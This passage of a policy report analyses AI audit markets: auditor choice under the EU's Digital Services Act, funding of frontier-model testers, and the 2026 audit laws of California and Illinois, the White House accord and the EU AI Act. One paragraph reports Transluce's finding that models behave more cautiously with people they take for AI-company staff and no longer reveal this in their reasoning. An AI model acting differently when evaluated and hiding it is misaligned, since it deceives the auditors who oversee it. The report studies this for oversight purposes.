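One case can't show how often platforms punish critical auditors, and X may have had other reasons to switch auditors. Of the 19 platforms with two rounds of reports, 17 kept the same auditor, perhaps because they accepted criticism or because they received little of it. Some platforms responded constructively. For example, Zalando, a clothing retailer whose first audit found no outright violations, published a plan to carry out its auditor's recommendations.

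Unlike New York's law, the Digital Services Act solved the problem of participation by not letting companies decide whether to be audited. It still lets them choose their auditors, and the case of X suggests that this can undermine the audits.

The Act now covers a leading AI developer, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT will therefore need a yearly audit too, but an audit under rules for online platforms may reveal little about dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.

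### Who tests frontier models

Outside testing of the most capable models still depends mostly on invitations from developers. The testers' funding varies widely. METR, a non-profit evaluator, runs mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute use public money and don't charge.

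AI auditing became more commercial in 2026. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as customers of a growing industry and says that evaluators' pay has risen sharply. A business newsletter is weak evidence about contracts, but the trend it describes is plausible. Higher pay would help auditors compete with developers for staff. But if developers fund it, evaluators also have more to lose by displeasing them.

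Access may also be changing. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, partly to verify any agreement to slow development. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, evaluators at Anthropic would get about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove confidential or security-sensitive details, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

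Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because even a million documents can be useless. But he worries that evaluators who are given a desk at the company and invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended.

Chiodo also argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. By that standard, few evaluators could audit a whole company, and one with a few dozen staff would have to focus on particular risks.

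Auditors with good access can still miss problems. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that leading models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people they took for employees of AI companies. If models treat auditors the same way, auditors will see better behaviour than ordinary users do. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, said that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, which makes the problem harder to spot.

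Developers choose which evaluators to invite, which version of a model to share and how long the tests last, so the published evaluations are not a random sample of models or developers. Developers that invite outsiders may be more careful than those that don't, and evaluators may soften a harsh report if they expect to lose access over it. We therefore can't use these evaluations to estimate how safe the industry is, or how developers would behave if audits were compulsory.

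### Whether free government tests displace private auditors

A government institute that tests models for free can take business from private auditors. In the earlier example, six developers buy 24 audits a year, which is enough for three auditors. Suppose an institute replaces one of each developer's four audits. The remaining 18 would give the three auditors six each, fewer than the 7.5 each needs, so one would leave. If the institute also hired experienced testers at higher salaries, the other two would find it harder to keep their staff.

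An institute can also make entry cheaper. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, a free software tool for testing AI. If such tools cut each auditor's fixed costs in the example from $2 million to $1 million, the break-even point would fall to about 5.8 audits per auditor. Three auditors could then cover their costs with the remaining 18 audits, even with the institute doing free tests.

The institute is therefore more likely to expand the private market if it shares its methods, trains people who later join audit firms, and concentrates on subjects that need secret information, such as some weapons risks. It is more likely to displace private auditors if developers can cite a free government test as a reason not to buy another. To measure the net effect, we would need to compare similar developers with and without free tests, but there are few leading developers, and several work with the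 same institutes.

### The British assurance market

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide did outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. The number working in AI assurance of any kind is much larger. A British government study published in 2024 counted 524 firms selling it in the UK, which employed about 12,500 people and contributed roughly £1 billion a year to the economy.

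The two figures measure different things. "Assurance" in the British study means any product or service that helps check whether an AI system is trustworthy, including software that companies use to check their own systems. Only 84 of the 524 firms specialised in it, and most of the others, such as consultancies, also had other lines of business. Some of these firms could start auditing frontier models if it paid well enough, but the total doesn't show how many have the skills or what fee would persuade them.

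## What the audit laws of 2026 offer auditors and firms

In 2026, Illinois made yearly outside audits compulsory for the largest AI developers, and California created a register of AI auditors and a higher status for those with proven expertise. That year, six companies also promised the White House they would hire auditors. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires outside checks of a few kinds of AI system.

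| | California | Illinois | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must firms have an audit? | No | Yes, large frontier developers from 2028 | No | Only for some systems |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| What does a firm gain by joining or lose by refusing? | It can use the audit as evidence in court | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Mainly reputation | It can't sell the system |
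| What does entry cost an auditor? | A yearly fee and paperwork, plus proof of expertise for the higher status | No licence, but the auditor must show competence | Nothing specified | Official approval and usually liability insurance |
| Who checks the auditor? | A state agency, mainly after complaints | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | A national authority |
| What can happen after a miss? | Removal from the register, if the auditor broke the rules | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Loss of approval |

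In all four schemes the firm chooses and pays its own auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat's old system. The schemes differ in how much work they create and in how easily a careless auditor can lose that work. The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, and the companies in the accord are still hiring. Conclusions drawn from the models about these schemes are therefore inferences, and the audit costs used below come from the invented market of six developers.

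### California's register and its higher status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws in September 2026, as CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 sets minimum rules for anyone who sells a certain kind of audit, and SB 813 lets auditors apply for the higher status.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or carry out a "covered" audit from January 2029 without registering with the state. A covered audit checks the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Tests of what a model can do, such as METR's, would probably not count unless a state law depended on them.

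To register, an auditor describes its services in up to 500 words, lists its certifications and submits its standard procedure, but doesn't sit an examination. It also pays a yearly fee, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered all of that, fifty auditors would pay $100,000 to $200,000 each, and twenty would pay $250,000 to $500,000. The third auditor in the invented market earned $300,000 a year more than its outside option, so the fee with twenty auditors could drive it out.

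Licensed accountants can meet the law's rules on independence and reporting by following their own professional standards. If the state thinks an accountant has broken the law, the accountancy board investigates. Accounting firms already have procedures for following these standards, so entering the market costs them less than it would cost a new company of AI researchers.

Auditors may not check their own work, or assign anyone who worked on the audited subject for the client in the past year. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. This looser rule makes audit work more attractive to people who hope to join a developer later, like the young regulators who move to banks in Bond and Glode's model, but it also gives them a reason not to offend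 a future employer.

The state agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports misconduct. It can remove the auditor from the register, but only after giving the auditor a chance to contest the decision or correct the problem. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations, and these employees are probably the most likely to know about skipped tests. But the law doesn't require the state to repeat any audits, and New York City's hiring law has shown that a regulator may find little if it waits for complaints.

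Suppose an auditor can save $100,000 by skipping tests and has a one in ten chance of being caught. By the same reasoning as for vigilant payments, the threat of removal deters it only if losing its registration would cost it more than $1 million. The third auditor in the invented market would need more than three years to earn $1 million above its outside option.

SB 813 addresses quality more directly. By January 2028, the state must publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants submit their methods and qualifications, and the state can suspend or end an auditor's status for reasons such as poor standards, conflicts of interest or weak cybersecurity. Clients who can't judge an auditor themselves could rely on this status, and good auditors could charge more because of it.

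How well this works will depend on who writes the criteria. The law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but their employers would be the auditors' clients.

The law also states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Applying for the status therefore adds to an auditor's fixed costs in the entry condition without guaranteeing any audits.

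### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

Earlier drafts of the bill, reproduced alongside the final text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily. In the first version that dealt with AI, certification was an affirmative defence. A developer sued for injury or property damage could escape liability by showing that a state-approved private body had certified its system at the time. The next version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the claimant would have had to disprove.

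Lawmakers later removed the presumption too. Under the final law, the fact that an audit met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. SB 813 therefore gives audited firms no legal protection. It confirms that they can use an audit as evidence, which a court might well have allowed anyway.

To illustrate how this change affects participation with invented numbers, suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, an expected loss of $10 million a year.

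| What an audit provides | Assumed effect on the chance of losing | Value to the developer per year |
|---|---|---|
| A complete defence | Falls to zero | $10 million |
| A presumption of reasonable care | Falls by half | $5 million |
| Evidence only | Falls by a twentieth | $500,000 |

If an audit costs $900,000, the first two rewards are enough to make the developer volunteer, but the third is not. The developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or find problems early, but it could get one without California's law.

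The lost protection would also have given developers a reason to seek certificates they didn't deserve. If a certificate is worth $10 million in court, a developer will pay a great deal for one, deserved or not. The early drafts required certifiers to withdraw certificates from systems that fell short, but doing so could have lost a certifier a valuable client. People harmed by a badly certified system would then have found it harder to win damages. The final law gives developers little reason to join, but it also gives them little reason to shop for a lenient auditor.

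A law could take a middle course and make the protection conditional, like Song and Han's strict rule, which rewards only signers who cooperate. For example, a developer could keep the presumption only if it corrected the problems its auditor found, and lose it if a later check showed that the audit was careless. The developer would then have a reason to hire a good auditor, if later checks were common enough.

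### Illinois creates demand but no licence

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says the law goes further than the California and New York safety laws because it requires a yearly independent audit. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

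The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these developers to publish a safety framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The auditor checks whether the developer meets this and related duties, such as reporting on new models and not making misleading statements about risk. The developer must give the auditor all the material the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read documents on site and take no notes.

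An auditor doesn't need a licence, but it must be competent, follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the firm it audits may have a financial interest in the other.

Six developers would need six compulsory audits a year, one each. An auditor in the invented market needs $4.5 million a year on top of the $400,000 it spends on each audit. Illinois offers no subsidy, so a single auditor doing all six would have to charge about $1.15 million per audit to stay in business. Two auditors doing three each would have to charge $1.9 million per audit.

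A developer can be fined at most $1 million for its first violation, so one that cared only about money might refuse the first audit even if it was certain to be fined. The maximum for each later violation is $3 million, which is enough to make either fee worth paying. In practice, large developers would probably also want to avoid the bad publicity of openly breaking the law.

These fees are for a specialist that does only AI audits. A large accounting firm can spread its fixed costs over many other clients, and its staff can return to other work after the audit, so it could enter the market for a fee not much more than the $400,000 cost of each audit. The Illinois mandate is therefore more likely to attract existing firms that hire a few AI experts than to create new AI audit companies.

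The developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the audit's results. This rules out both a bonus for a favourable report and a bounty paid by the developer. But the auditor loses nothing if it overlooks a problem, so, as in Bova and colleagues' model without government payments, it has no financial reason to invest in good tools.

The main check on auditors is publicity. Each report has to explain the auditor's methods, list the people involved and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor that only read policy documents would have to disclose that, and journalists or rival auditors could point it out. As in the models with commentators, this check works only if somebody has a reason to read the reports carefully.

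Developers that break their own frameworks face the same fines as those that refuse an audit. Even the smallest developer covered earns more than $1 million a day, so a first fine is less than one day's revenue. That is too little to deter a developer that can launch a profitable model weeks earlier by skipping a promised test.

An honest report also gives the state's Attorney General evidence against the developer. The developer can reduce that risk by hiring a lenient auditor or by promising less in its framework. The law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, but lets the developer set its own danger thresholds and choose its safeguards. A company with a vague framework can pass an audit more easily than one with a demanding framework, although it may be less safe.

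The laws of California and Illinois partly fill each other's gaps, since only California can assess auditors and only Illinois creates demand for them. An auditor with California's higher status could use it as proof of competence in Illinois. If developers came to prefer such auditors, the status would be worth applying for, even though neither state requires it. However, developers with a lot to hide would have less reason to prefer them.

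### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls to monitor its models during training and use, an internal team to check that these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

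It also had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. The companies may hire auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to check. They haven't agreed on a deadline for finishing the audits.

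Auditors already in business benefit when six large clients look for help in the same month, and fees may rise. A new firm couldn't hire staff and build tools in that time. Buying tools with no other use would also be risky if a company had only made a voluntary promise, because it could end the work after one shallow report and still say it had hired an auditor.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not specifying who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it assesses, or agreed to exclude major risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter requirements, but the omissions are apparent from the accord's terms.

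The missing requirements may also explain why the companies were willing to sign. An expensive pledge is hard to sustain when it binds its members regardless of what their rivals do. This one only requires them to hire someone, and they choose how much that person examines. In Han's terms, the accord gets companies to sign but has no budget for getting them to comply.

The accord could still become more important, because its signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Illinois allows developers to follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own if those rules require independent audits that are at least as strict. The accord wouldn't qualify in its present form because it doesn't require anything, but a federal law based on it might. One federal audit could then replace the Illinois one, and auditors would have no more work than before.

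### Outside checks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans firms from selling some AI systems in the EU without a certificate. This gives those firms a much stronger reason to be audited than a $1 million fine would, but the Act as adopted in 2024 requires certificates for few systems. Most firms that make high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, can check their own compliance.

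There are two main exceptions. AI in products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, has to pass the AI checks as part of the same process. Makers of systems that use biometric data, for example to recognise faces, may check their own systems only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they need a certificate from a notified body.

This makes demand hard to predict. A company that prepares to certify biometric systems could lose most of its potential clients once the standards are complete. The most capable general-purpose models don't need a certificate.

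Notified bodies must show a national authority that they are competent and independent, and they normally need liability insurance. The authority monitors them and can restrict, suspend or withdraw their approval. An auditor therefore has more to lose from careless work than under the accord or in Illinois, if the authority discovers it. But these requirements also raise fixed costs in a market where few firms are required to hire a notified body. Bodies that already certify medical devices or machinery have an advantage because they can add AI systems to the products they certify.

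They have also had to plan around uncertain dates. The Act's requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026 to biometric and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. As with medical devices, an auditor that prepares early may have to pay its staff for months before any client has to hire it.

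### Whether there are enough auditors

*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a newspaper column republished on an accountancy website, argues that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The technology trade groups made a similar argument to Illinois lawmakers before the law passed.

Researchers who favour outside checks share part of this concern. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, concludes that the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI.

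Supporters of the laws expect demand for audits to create a profession of AI auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to the large accounting firms and describes the new state laws as their foundation. It adds that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license AI auditors, and suggests the state could become a good place to start an AI auditing company. The coalition is not neutral about the laws, since it campaigns for AI regulation and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

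Audit providers seem to be responding. Desai reports that the AICPA (the professional body for American accountants) and a company called AIUC have begun to offer a joint service that combines a standard examination of a company's security with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. This shows that accountants and AI testers can work together, but testing a business's AI agents is a very different task from judging whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

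The two sides are partly talking about different audits. Illinois requires auditors to check whether a developer follows its own documents and whether its internal controls work. Accounting firms could do much of this with help from a few AI safety experts, just as three of them did most of the first audits under the Digital Services Act. There is no similar supply of people who can tell whether a developer's tests would catch a dangerous new ability. The mandate will probably create a profession that is good at what the law requires, but Illinois doesn't require auditors to test models themselves.

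Illinois gave auditors almost 18 months to prepare between signing the law and the first audits. If testing tools take a year to build, an auditor would have to start by the beginning of 2027. But an auditor also has to consider whether the Illinois mandate will survive until 2028. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

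If the two-thirds threshold from the earlier example of a pending vote applied to the Illinois law, an auditor that gave the law a 60% chance of surviving would wait. An accounting firm that planned only to review documents would need no special tools and would lose little by waiting. The legal threat is therefore most likely to discourage auditors that would test models in depth, and to leave the first Illinois audits to firms that only review documents.
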